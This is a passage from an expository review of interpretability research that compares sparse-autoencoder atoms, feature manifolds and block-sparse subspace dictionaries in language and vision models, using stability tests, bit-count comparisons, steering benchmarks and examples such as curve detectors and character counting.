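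Paulo and Belrose saw the same decline in overlap and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. But in Gemini, the number of atoms matched across seeds rose from 470 to 17,856, while their share fell. The recovery principle predicts that the number will grow, but it doesn't predict that the share will stay constant. More common atoms were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, although any training method would probably learn common patterns more reliably than rare ones.

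The results also depend on what counts as a match. Paulo and Belrose required both encoders and decoders to agree, while Peng and colleagues compared decoders but not encoders. Leaving out encoders is reasonable for this theory, because Garg and colleagues showed that the directions for reading and writing a feature can differ. Peng and colleagues also compared the texts on which atoms were active. By that measure, 59.7 per cent of Gemini's 4,096 atoms and 66.4 per cent of Nemotron's persisted.

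For comparison, they also trained SAEs on artificial data generated from 4,096 known atoms, with eight active at a time, and set the SAEs to use the correct number of active atoms. In a typical setting, between 93.6 and 96.1 per cent of atoms persisted by activity, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The real dictionaries fall well short of that, perhaps because they used the wrong number of active atoms, or perhaps because some of what they represent isn't atomic.

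For the second test, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of atoms matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15 per cent of principal components, and usually about 1 per cent. Only two of the ten pairs of collections had no data in common, and principal components are an easy baseline to beat. They have to be perpendicular, so a change in the mix of topics can rotate many of them at once. K-means, which sorts texts into clusters and represents each by its average, would be a harder baseline, because a cluster of texts about tennis, for example, might well reappear in another collection. The researchers used k-means to study how common features are, but not for this comparison.

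The third test used hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of about 69,000 cities, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, the researchers used half of the data to find the single atom that best identified it, then scored that atom on the other half. At every level, the average score peaked with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. For the geography test, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because otherwise no dictionary reliably detected the continent.

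Broad atoms sometimes disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. The clearest example is the atom for words that begin with "a". The table shows how often the best such atom in each of three Gemini dictionaries was active on words with four different beginnings.

| Atoms in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
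| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row looks like absorption. The 2,048-atom dictionary has separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general atom is usually inactive where they apply. The largest dictionary also has the narrower atoms, but its general atom is active on nearly all the words.

Dictionary size may not explain the recovery, though. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active atoms in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the dip disappeared. They accept that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active atoms, which would be easier for SAE users to fix than a dictionary that is too small.

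### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with "molecules", dictionary atoms that mix several true atoms. Suppose a network represents a text about a cat as pet + cat and a text about a dog as pet + dog, where pet, cat and dog are perpendicular directions.

If a dictionary has room for only one atom, the best choice is a mixture of pet with smaller amounts of cat and dog. This atom is active on text about either animal, so it looks like an atom for pets. With two atoms, the best choices are pet + cat and pet + dog. No single atom is then active on all pets, so the broad feature seems to have split. With three, the dictionary can have separate atoms for pet, cat and dog, and the broad feature returns.

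The third atom doesn't always help. If pet and cat always have the same strength, the two mixtures already rebuild every text exactly, with one active atom instead of two. Separating pet and cat lowers the error only if their strengths vary independently and the dictionary allows enough active atoms to use both at once.

The account also explains some atoms with several meanings. In the 4,096-atom Gemini dictionary, one atom is active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from atoms in the largest dictionary and found that the main ones matched these meanings. They needed 17 atoms, some with negative weights, for a close fit, and they show only the five with the largest positive weights.

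Leask's meta-SAEs broke down atoms from large dictionaries into simpler ones, while Peng and colleagues broke down atoms from small dictionaries using large ones. These results are compatible, because a large dictionary that allows too few active atoms will contain molecules such as pet + cat, which a meta-SAE can separate. But together they mean that writing one atom as a sum of others doesn't establish which is more basic, since if "sidewalktree" is the sum of sidewalk and tree, then tree is "sidewalktree" minus sidewalk.

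### What a match can hide

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are almost never that close, so chance can't explain the matches. But within a single plane, 46 degrees is a loose threshold. Suppose two dictionaries each tile the same ring with eight atoms, 45 degrees apart. However the two sets are rotated relative to each other, each atom lies within 22.5 degrees of one in the other set, a similarity of at least 0.92. All eight would count as shared, even though each dictionary placed its atoms at arbitrary points on the ring. A larger dictionary with 64 tiles would also contain a match for each of the eight.

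Peng and colleagues' stricter count helps with this problem by accepting a pair only if neither atom has another possible partner above 0.7. In the example with eight tiles, every atom has at least two possible partners, so none would count. When they applied this rule to dictionaries trained on different texts, the share of matches barely fell, from between 26 and 59 per cent to between 25 and 57. The shared atoms are therefore mostly isolated directions rather than tiles on finely divided rings. This is some of the best evidence for the atomic account, but it covers only the atoms that match.

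At 32,768 atoms, more than half of Gemini's fail to persist, and these unmatched atoms may differ from the matched ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' result suggests that some unstable atoms could belong to stable subspaces. If so, there could be manifolds among them. But many could equally be rare atoms that need more data, or artefacts of training.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing the residual stream, the running activation that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Bhalla and colleagues catalogued their curves there. Embeddings summarise whole texts for comparison, so topics such as tennis or cheese may dominate them. A language model also has to track quantities such as the number of characters in a line, which seem more likely than topics to form curves.

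### Agreement between models

Atoms could also recur in different models. Peng and colleagues compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by the texts that activate their atoms. About 11,000 of the 131,072 atoms had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The matches include atoms for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. They speculate that different models might share one underlying set of atoms, but models trained on human writing are likely to recognise the same topics however they represent them. Rings of weekdays also recur across models, so recurrence across models doesn't favour atoms over manifolds.

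De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for agreement between the individual units, or axes, of different models without training dictionaries. They ran 12 language models on 627 sentences. For each unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations, which preserves every distance and angle but mixes the units.

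The average correlation between Pythia 160M and the other models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation fell in all 12 comparisons, including one with a copy of Pythia trained from another seed. Rotation also weakened the match with human brain scans recorded during reading, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The researchers call the original axes only *partially* canonical because the best rotation they could find did better.

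Rotation leaves the shape of every manifold unchanged, so a description of shape alone would miss whatever these axes contribute. However, the axes could be special whatever form the features take, because some network operations and common training algorithms act on each number separately. The result is evidence against individual axes being completely arbitrary, but it provides little support for dictionary atoms, which are different directions from the axes.

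### Do atoms stop dividing?

A sharper test would follow the atoms for one continuous concept as the dictionary grows. If the concept consists of atomic features, the number of atoms should stop rising once the dictionary includes all of those features, provided that enough atoms can be active at once. If the dictionary is tiling a manifold, the number should keep rising, and each atom should cover a narrower range. These predictions are inferred from the two accounts, not taken from a published result.

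As a dictionary grows, neighbouring atoms that tile a manifold should become more similar. On a ring centred on the origin, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with 12 tiles, 0.97 with 24 and 0.99 with 48. Molecules should instead become less similar as they separate, because they lose the ingredient they share. Peng and colleagues found such a decrease among Gemini's atoms for words beginning with "a", whose median similarity fell from 0.144 at 32,768 atoms to 0.008 at 131,072. However, the larger dictionary could also have twice as many active atoms, and first letters aren't a continuous concept, so the comparison would need repeating with a continuous concept such as hue. Dates would be a poor choice, because Christmas and many other days could reasonably have atoms of their own.

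If the number of atoms levelled off, that wouldn't rule out a manifold, because a small group of atoms that together capture a ring would also stop growing. Researchers would then have to check how the atoms' strengths vary together. The dictionary might also stop dividing hue because colours are rare in its training data and other features reduce the error more. Training more dictionaries on text that mentions colours much more often would help to test this. The number of atoms should stay about the same if there are none left to find, and rise if the atoms are tiles of a manifold.

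## Building dictionaries from subspaces and comparing their cost

Bhalla and colleagues had to regroup a manifold's scattered atoms after training. A more direct approach is to make the dictionary's basic unit a plane or larger subspace from the start. Researchers can then train both kinds of dictionary on the same activations and compare how compactly each describes them.

### Switching on whole blocks

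Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call their design a block-sparse featurizer, where a featurizer is any method of breaking activations into parts. They start from Bhalla and colleagues' model, in which an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. They add the assumption that each manifold fits into a flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, *b*. The dictionary consists of *G* blocks of *b* directions each, and it processes an activation in four steps:

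1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix to get *b* numbers for every block. These numbers can be negative.
2. It calculates the norm of each block, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
3. It keeps the *k* blocks with the largest norms and sets the numbers in all the others to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results.

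Suppose *b* is 2 and two blocks have the numbers (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.1). A dictionary of separate atoms would pick the 0.9 first. The block-sparse featurizer compares the blocks' norms, which are 0.99 and 0.91, so it picks the first block and keeps both of its numbers.

A block's coefficients can be negative, so two directions can combine to give any point in their plane, and one block can represent the whole ring of weekdays. The block's norm then measures how strongly the activation represents a weekday, and the angle inside the block gives the day.

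No direction inside a block is special. Rotating both directions of a two-dimensional block by 45 degrees changes a point's coordinates from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), but its norm and the reconstruction stay the same, so the training objective is the same for either pair of directions. Labeling the directions one by one, as people label SAE atoms, would therefore be a mistake. Fel and colleagues instead run PCA on a block's contributions across many inputs and plot the result.

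They derive the selection of whole blocks from a statistical model. Suppose each concept is present with probability *π*, independently of the others, and its point is then equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball of volume *V*. If the noise has variance *σ*², the most probable code minimizes

½‖*x* − *zD*‖² + *λ* × (number of active blocks), where *λ* = *σ*² ln[(1 − *π*)*V*/*π*]

The penalty *λ* applies once per block, regardless of how many of the block's numbers are in use. For a large enough ball, *V* grows with *b*, so a bigger block must improve the reconstruction more to justify switching it on. Because a point can be anywhere in the ball, a two-dimensional block describes a filled disc rather than a ring. The method looks for the flat space that contains a manifold, and someone has to examine the manifold's shape afterwards.

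Finding the most probable code exactly would take too long in general, so the researchers propose three approximations:

- The **vanilla** variant follows the four steps above and learns its encoder and decoder separately.
- The **Grassmannian** variant keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and of length 1. It encodes an activation by measuring it along those same directions, then multiplies the results by one learned number.
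- The **group lasso** variant has no fixed number of active blocks. It subtracts a learned threshold from each block's norm and switches off any block that falls below zero. With a threshold of 2, a block with the numbers (3, 4) and norm 5 shrinks to (1.8, 2.4) and norm 3. Training also penalizes the sum of the norms.

### A test with known shapes

To check whether training finds the right blocks, Fel and colleagues built artificial data from 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the concepts were single directions, and the rest were circles, spheres, helices and four other shapes. Each data point was the sum of four concepts. Together the concepts need about 237 dimensions, more than the space has, so they have to overlap. They overlap much more than the concepts in Bhalla and colleagues' similar benchmark.

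For each concept, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the concept's presence and measured how much of the variance in the concept's contribution that block alone reconstructed. The three variants had an *R*² of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible when the true subspaces are known. A TopK SAE reached only about 0.53, even though it could use as many atoms per concept as the concept's ambient dimension. This SAE was a block-sparse featurizer with *b* set to 1, so its atoms could have negative strengths, and two of them would have been enough to represent a circle.

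The researchers generated these data to fit the block model. Every shape lay in a flat space of at most three dimensions, and each data point was the sum of contributions from exactly four shapes. They also reported each method at its best settings, which for the vanilla variant meant blocks of four directions with four blocks active. The test shows that training can find blocks where they exist, which Bhalla and colleagues' theorem about capture left open for ordinary SAEs. It can't show that a real network's activations have this structure.

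### Adding several parts or choosing one

Others have also proposed multidimensional units for language models. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue mathematically that a dictionary with one direction per feature must split multidimensional features. Francel's SMixAE (2026) also gives each unit several coordinates, but it first passes the activation through a modified ReLU. It scored 0.71 on the synthetic test, and 0.85 after Fel and colleagues removed the ReLU and made it select blocks separately for each input.

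Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use an older statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers. It divides activation space into regions, each with a centre *μ* and a few directions of local variation, which are the columns of a matrix *W*. An activation in a region is

*x* = *μ* + *Wz* + noise

where *z* lists how far the activation lies from the centre along each local direction. The researchers fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions each, to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One region in Llama covers genres of fiction. Moving an activation to its centre makes words such as "thriller" and "romance" more likely, and moving along one of its local directions favours detective and spy stories.

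The formula contains one centre and one set of local directions because, in this model, each activation comes from a single region. When several regions are plausible, the model averages their reconstructions with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a network represents weekdays in one plane and months in another, and a text about a Tuesday in March has the activation (1, 0, 1, 0), with the day in the first two numbers and the month in the last two. A mixture with one region per plane, each centred on the origin, can produce (1, 0, 0, 0) for the day or (0, 0, 1, 0) for the month. Equal weights give (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which has the right direction but half the length, and no other weights that add up to 1 give (1, 0, 1, 0). A single region could span both planes, but then day and month would no longer be separate parts.

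This explains why the mixture scored only about 0.38 on the synthetic data, which consist of sums. When Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but added several together, the score rose to about 0.88. They consider this a stopgap because it drops the model's assumption that each activation comes from one region.

The mixture does better on real activations. Shafran and colleagues tested whether replacing selected parts of an activation changed a model's answers as predicted. For a place's continent, their parts scored 81.6 per cent in Llama, compared with 70.6 for SAE atoms and 81.1 for distributed alignment search, which trains on labelled examples. In Gemma, the regions' centres alone were enough for continents. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres cut the score from 80 to 39 per cent. The information is therefore split between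 which region an activation falls in and where it lies within that region.

But the mixture also splits some concepts across regions, though each region has several dimensions. In 61 per cent of cases, at least one of the three regions nearest to a given region shared its theme. The researchers conclude that a broad concept such as emotion often covers several neighbouring regions.

### Units that square their readings

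An SAE atom measures how far an activation extends along a direction. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, square such measurements and combine them, using a design that also appears in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). The strength of one unit is

*λ*₁(*v*₁·*x*)² + *λ*₂(*v*₂·*x*)² + …

where the *v*s are perpendicular directions and the *λ*s are fixed weights. If there are two directions and both weights are 1, the strength is the squared distance from the origin in their plane. It is the same all the way round a centred ring, just like the norm of a block. If the second weight is −1 instead, the unit responds to activations that extend along the first direction but not the second. A block's norm can't express this kind of exception.

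The autoencoder reconstructs the products of every pair of numbers in the activation, not the numbers themselves. These products stay the same if every number changes sign, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish *x* from −*x*. This saves a unit when a network stores one concept along both halves of a line. On a ring of months, however, January and July are opposite each other, so the unit's strength is the same for both. To tell them apart, one has to measure the original activation along the *v*s.

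Dooms and colleagues report that units with several directions reconstruct language-model activations better than units with one. They also found that dictionaries trained with different assumptions about shape learned different units but recovered the same subspace, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' result for different seeds. A subspace may therefore be a more stable unit of description than the directions a particular dictionary uses.

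### Counting the bits

Reconstruction error can't decide between blocks and atoms. It falls whenever a dictionary has more blocks, more active blocks or larger ones. Fel and colleagues therefore use minimum description length, the principle that the best description of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to transmit. They imagine sending activations to someone who needs them only to a certain accuracy, and add up four costs:

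- **Support:** which blocks are active.
- **Code:** the numbers inside the active blocks.
- **Residual:** the corrections that bring the reconstruction up to the required accuracy.
- **Dictionary:** the directions themselves, sent once, with the cost divided among all the activations.

Blocks save the most bits in specifying which directions are active (the support). Specifying 10 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits. If each block has three directions, the dictionary contains 30,000 directions and 30 are active. Specifying 30 separate atoms out of 30,000 takes about 338 bits. Blocks therefore save about 227 bits, because one label identifies three directions. The sender also has to transmit 30 numbers in either case.

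This calculation assumes that every choice of 30 atoms is equally likely. If three atoms in an SAE were nearly always active together, a better coding scheme could give them a single label and save most of the bits that a block saves. Part of the advantage of blocks may therefore come from using a coding scheme that doesn't account for which atoms tend to occur together.

The other bit counts depend on how much error the receiver will accept. A number in the code takes roughly ½ log₂(*s*/*δ*) bits, where *s* is its variance and *δ* the accepted squared error. It takes 2 bits if *s* is 16 times *δ*, and none if *s* is smaller than *δ*. Halving the accepted error adds half a bit to every number that has to be sent. The scheme counts bits for flat subspaces, so it includes both coordinates of a point on a ring, although the angle would be enough. A scheme that used curvature might favour manifolds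 more strongly.

The researchers applied this method to DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels. It divides an image into patches and represents each patch with an activation of 768 numbers. To choose an acceptable error, they rounded these numbers more and more coarsely and measured how well the activations still worked for vision tasks. Performance at classifying images and marking out the objects in them barely declined until about 20 per cent of the variance was lost, but depth estimation kept 95 per cent of its accuracy only if the loss was no more than about 10 per cent. For the main results, they accepted a 20 per cent error.

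At that level, the Grassmannian variant needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four directions, and it beat single directions at every dictionary size and number of active blocks. For the vanilla variant, the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions needed the fewest bits in some settings. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the differences near the minimum are small, and they trust the general advantage of moderate-sized blocks more than any exact size.

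Their comparison also differs from the worked example above because it kept the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed while increasing *b*. Specifying the support, meaning which blocks were active, therefore took the same number of bits at every block size, and a dictionary with blocks of three had three times as many directions as the SAE it outperformed. It did better because its smaller residual outweighed the extra numbers in its code. Matching the total number of directions would test more directly whether the directions belong in groups. The researchers' settings include suitable pairs, such as 8,192 blocks of four with 16 active and 32,768 atoms with 64 active. Specifying the support would take about 164 bits for the blocks and 664 for the atoms.

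### How many dimensions a concept has

A block with room for 16 dimensions may not use them all. To measure how many it uses, Fel and colleagues calculated the stable rank of its code, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the widest direction. It is 1 if a block varies along one line and 16 if it varies equally in 16 directions. In DINOv3 the average levelled off near 3, even when each block had 16 directions. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a plain-language account of the work by Fel, Kowal and Byun, adds that a block's stable rank rarely exceeds 4. It concludes that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, perhaps because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

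A block can have a stable rank of 3 and still use all 16 of its dimensions. This happens if one direction accounts for a third of the block's variance and the other 15 share the rest equally. The effective rank, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread over all the directions, would be about 11.5 for this block. The researchers also calculated the effective rank, which was roughly ten out of a possible 16 in the vanilla and Grassmannian variants and under three in the group lasso variant. The number of dimensions in a typical concept therefore depends on both the measure and the variant.

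A block with several dimensions might contain several concepts. If a network had separate atoms for fur, whiskers and pointed ears, training the dictionary might put all three in one block because they often occur together. The block would then have three dimensions without representing a three-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues' separability and mixture indices could help to distinguish such a block from one that does represent a three-dimensional feature.

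### Curve detectors

Curve detection in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, provides a test on a concept that researchers already knew well. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in the network's early layers that each respond most strongly to curves at one orientation. Together, these neurons cover the full circle of orientations with some gaps. In 2024, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found atoms that fill most of the gaps. Both the neurons and the atoms looked like separate detectors.

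Fel and colleagues found a single block that is active for curves at every orientation. They showed the network artificial curves, rotated them gradually through 360 degrees, and recorded the block's contribution. The contributions formed a closed loop, which the researchers split into waves. The first three waves complete one, two and three cycles per turn, and account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance respectively. The second wave has the same value after a curve is turned by 180 degrees, which would explain why Chris Olah and colleagues had seen some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

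Enough waves can reproduce any closed loop, so the researchers checked whether the second and third could have come from noise. They kept the first wave of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total size, and passed the result through the same block. Each higher wave then accounted for about 0.04 per cent of the variance. The real waves are not noise, but this is a weak test, because noise changes abruptly from one angle to the next, while any smooth loop that isn't a perfect circle will have much of its remaining variance in the slower waves. The same pattern of declining waves followed from symmetry in the earlier example of the twelve months, and its presence in a vision network suggests that the explanation may apply beyond text.

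Fel and colleagues argue that the many SAE atoms are an artefact of the method and that the network has one continuous manifold. The loop supports their claim about the atoms. The neurons, however, are parts of the network's computation whatever dictionary is trained, because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each one separately. The loop describes what the neurons represent together. Testing whether later layers depend on it as a whole would require moving the activation around the loop and checking whether those layers respond as if the curve in the image had turned.

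### Lighting, shadows and pretzels

The researchers also looked for concepts that nobody had mapped before. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around and above them. They ranked the blocks of a DINOv3 dictionary by how closely each one followed the lighting across all twelve. Of the two blocks that stood out, one tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object and the other the volume of shadow it cast. Both did so for every object, so they seem to represent the lighting rather than a particular shape.

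The renderer determines the light exactly, so this is a better check than a label written from a few example images. The sunlight block's norm followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. But a norm is a single number, so an ordinary atom could in principle follow brightness just as well. Evidence for a multidimensional concept would have to come from what varies inside the block.

Blocks also did better than single directions at recognizing ImageNet's object classes when each class could use only one block. This comparison somewhat favors blocks, because the researchers fitted the best direction within the block for every class, whereas a single atom has only one direction. The maps of where each concept was active in an image were also about five times smoother with blocks of four than with single directions. Concepts such as light, which vary gradually across a scene, should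 produce smoother maps.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence up to this point was statistical, so they used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates images from text, to test whether moving within a block changes what a model does. They asked it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen value for four generation steps. Different values gave pretzels with different twists and knots. For hats, men and cups of coffee, they laid a flexible grid over the values that each block normally takes and generated one image per grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, though the grid's two axes had no clear meanings.

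The grid follows the cloud's shape, so it stays close to values that occur naturally. The researchers argue that the images should therefore remain natural, but they don't report measuring image quality along the paths. As with steering in language models, a comparison with straight paths inside the same block would help show how much the curvature contributes.

### Language models and outside checks

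All results from block-sparse featurizers on real networks come from vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that the method wouldn't suit language or video if applied directly, because those activations may have temporal or hierarchical structure that blocks leave out. The test *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) doesn't include block-sparse featurizers, but it compares subspaces with single directions in four language models. It uses six concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years.

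For each method, they took the shape it found for a concept, sampled 30 points from it, and moved the model's activation towards each point while the model answered unrelated prompts. A language model judged whether the answers mentioned the concept, read fluently and followed the instructions. Another score measured variety, since a method that produced only answers about dogs would not have found the whole concept of animals. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

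In Gemma 3 1B, the five methods that fit a flat subspace around a concept's average scored between 1.54 and 1.59. The mixture of factor analysers scored 1.40, a selection of SAE atoms 0.99, and the two single-direction methods 1.04 and 0.68. Sampling at random in all directions around the concept's average scored 1.39, so much of the benefit came from centring on that average, although random sampling did considerably worse in the other models. Scores also changed little as the subspaces grew from 1 to 16 dimensions, so they don't particularly support a typical size of three.

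These results suggest a possible problem for block-sparse featurizers, whose blocks all pass through the origin. Such a block needs three dimensions to contain a ring centred somewhere else, two for the ring and one to reach its centre. But the procedure also favours methods that use the average. It blends the activation with the sampled point, so a point near the origin weakens everything else in the activation. SAE atoms were also at a disadvantage because their dictionaries were trained on general text, while the flat subspaces came from examples of the concept.

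For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also tested a curve fitted by Wurgaft and colleagues' method:

| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve fitted without some of the days | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE atoms | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
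| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The flat subspaces were also built without some of the days, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the best flat subspace did as well as the curve in one model and better in the other two. This gives some support for using flat subspaces in place of curved sets. However, the test covers only one layer per model, and it measures whether a method can produce every day, not whether it can produce them in order.

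Outside criticism of block-sparse featurizers has so far been brief. In an online forum thread about *Structuring Sparsity*, one commenter welcomed the change from directions to subspaces but objected that a dictionary still only ranks approximations by how well they fit. The commenter would prefer to read the exact manifold from a network's weights, but gave no method. Bilinear autoencoders partly meet this preference, because one can use a unit's weights to calculate the shape it responds to without running any data. However, those weights belong to the autoencoder and must still be trained to fit the network's activations.

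## Which description people can understand and use

A dictionary of blocks may describe activations in fewer bits than a dictionary of atoms, but bits don't measure how well a person understands the result. Depending on their purpose, people using either description may need to name its units, tell whether the list has gaps, and work out how the units combine to produce the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms. A few reliable names may be enough for the pragmatic kind, but the ambitious kind needs a complete list of units.

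### Naming the units

Atoms are easy to look up. For any text, an atom is either active or not, so people can search a dictionary for a topic, find the texts that activate an atom, and count them. They can also group atoms into families by comparing when each one is active. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow atoms in their largest Gemini dictionary. One chain runs from food through potatoes to hash browns, and another from music through jazz to John Coltrane.

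An atom's label fits its strongest examples best, but Peng and colleagues also sampled weaker ones. Their atom for mechanical bearings is most active on texts about ball bearings and similar parts. At less than a third of that strength, it also responds to *Bearing an Hourglass*, a fantasy novel, and to a problem about a ship anchored off a shoreline, presumably because such problems involve compass bearings. Treating an atom as either present or absent therefore requires someone to choose a threshold.

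Labels for tiles can mislead even when they fit, as the rhyme and temperature examples showed. T-Tech found this problem when they studied character counting in open models. They selected the atoms whose activity varied most with position in the line. One atom in Llama 3.1 8B peaks about 62 characters after the last line break, and one in Gemma 2 9B peaks at about 69. In each of these two models, the peaks of the top 20 atoms cover almost the whole line, and the space spanned by the selected atoms preserves most of the counting curve. But the automatic labels often sounded plausible while missing that the atoms track position. T-Tech don't report how often this happened.

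The cause is probably that the labeller sees only excerpts. A language model that reads a dozen of them can't easily detect that the marked token is always about 62 characters into its line. Gurnee and colleagues had the same trouble with dozens of atoms in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They couldn't tell the atoms apart by reading examples, and the differences became clear only when they ran the atoms on synthetic text. They suspect that AI agents could produce better labels, but an agent would still have to try plotting an atom's activity against the character count.

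Once someone has found the curve, a single name such as "characters since the last line break" can replace all those labels. The name also allows a more precise prediction, because it implies where on the curve each new text should fall. But a manifold is easy to name only if its coordinates match something people already measure. The axes of Fel and colleagues' image grids, for example, had no clear meanings. Shapes that span more than three dimensions are also hard to inspect. Gurnee and colleagues had to split their counting curve, which spans six dimensions, into two three-dimensional plots.

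Researchers can test an atom's label by checking whether a reader who knows only the label can predict when the atom is active. They have no agreed equivalent test for manifolds. A full label for a manifold would have to specify the variable, its range and how its values map onto the shape, and a test would have to score the reader's predictions of positions on the manifold.

Some units may have no suitable name under either description, leaving an atom with only an identification number and a manifold with only a set of coordinates. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers could learn where a representation occurs, when it is present and what happens when they change it, yet have no human concept for what it represents. They argue that there are more possible distinctions between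 a model's internal states than there are finite descriptions. This is a mathematical claim about possibilities, and they accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions that people can't describe.

### Checking the list for gaps

No one has a correct list of a language model's features to compare a dictionary with, so one substitute is to test SAEs on artificial data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in such a test. Peng and colleagues' simulations were much more encouraging, but recovery rates can depend on how researchers generate the data, how many atoms they allow to be active, and what they count as a match. Neither result shows what share of a real model's features an SAE recovers.

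Another substitute is agreement between models. Peng and colleagues matched roughly 11,000 atoms between Gemini and Nemotron at a correlation of at least 0.7, about 8 per cent of each dictionary. The number of matches rises with dictionary size, but the share generally falls. A match also doesn't guarantee that an atom represents a single concept. The bearings atom matches a Nemotron atom at a correlation of 0.71, partly because both mix the same meanings and respond to the same fantasy novel.

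Peng and colleagues find it remarkable that people can understand the atoms, since networks might have learned ones that people couldn't. They conjecture that people and models both describe a huge range of situations using a few concepts at a time, and that this pushes both towards the same concepts. They compare this to Swadesh lists, which contain concepts that nearly every language has a word for, such as "knee", "river" and "to drink". Training on human writing is a simpler explanation, both for why people can understand the atoms and for the matches between models.

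The conjecture seems weakest for continuous quantities. The Swadesh concepts include red and green, but Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian requires speakers to distinguish light blue from dark blue, while English has one broad word for both. Two languages can both have a word for knees and still divide colours differently. If dictionaries behave similarly, atoms for separate things should match across models more often than atoms that each cover part of a continuous quantity. Researchers could test this by comparing the match rates of the two kinds.

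Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes covered the counting curve with atoms that were active over very similar ranges, so a larger dictionary doesn't always cut a curve into finer pieces. They suggest that the start of the line anchors these ranges. If that is right, the ranges might be less stable on a ring, which has no start. They also saw some splitting. Of three atoms active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responded to lines of any width, another mainly to wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

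Unlike a set of tiles, a manifold has no gaps, so the counting curve has a place for every count. But manifolds are harder to list than atoms. Bhalla and colleagues' catalogue for Llama contains concepts that they chose to look for, and their method for finding others starts from SAE atoms. Gurnee and colleagues also needed atoms. They first tried to understand line breaking with only probes and patching, and made little progress, partly because they probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also didn't expect the model to represent line width only at line breaks. They learned from the atoms what to look for and where.

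### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the atomic and geometric descriptions of character counting are both valid, apart from reconstruction error, but leave the reader with different amounts of complexity. The difference is clearest when units interact. Suppose ten atoms cover the character count and another ten cover the line width. The atomic description of how each attention head compares the two needs 100 weights, one for every pair of atoms. The geometric description needs only one offset between the two curves per head.

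They call the extra burden of the atomic description a "complexity tax". They still consider any true and understandable account of a computation an achievement, and dictionaries can produce one automatically. But readers who stop at that account may understand the model in a needlessly complicated way.

The 100 weights in this example follow a pattern. If someone sorted the atoms by character count and line width, the large weights would form a diagonal band, and the rule would be fairly obvious. But sorting them this way amounts to discovering the curve, so the weights are harder to interpret mainly for readers who don't know which atoms belong together or in what order.

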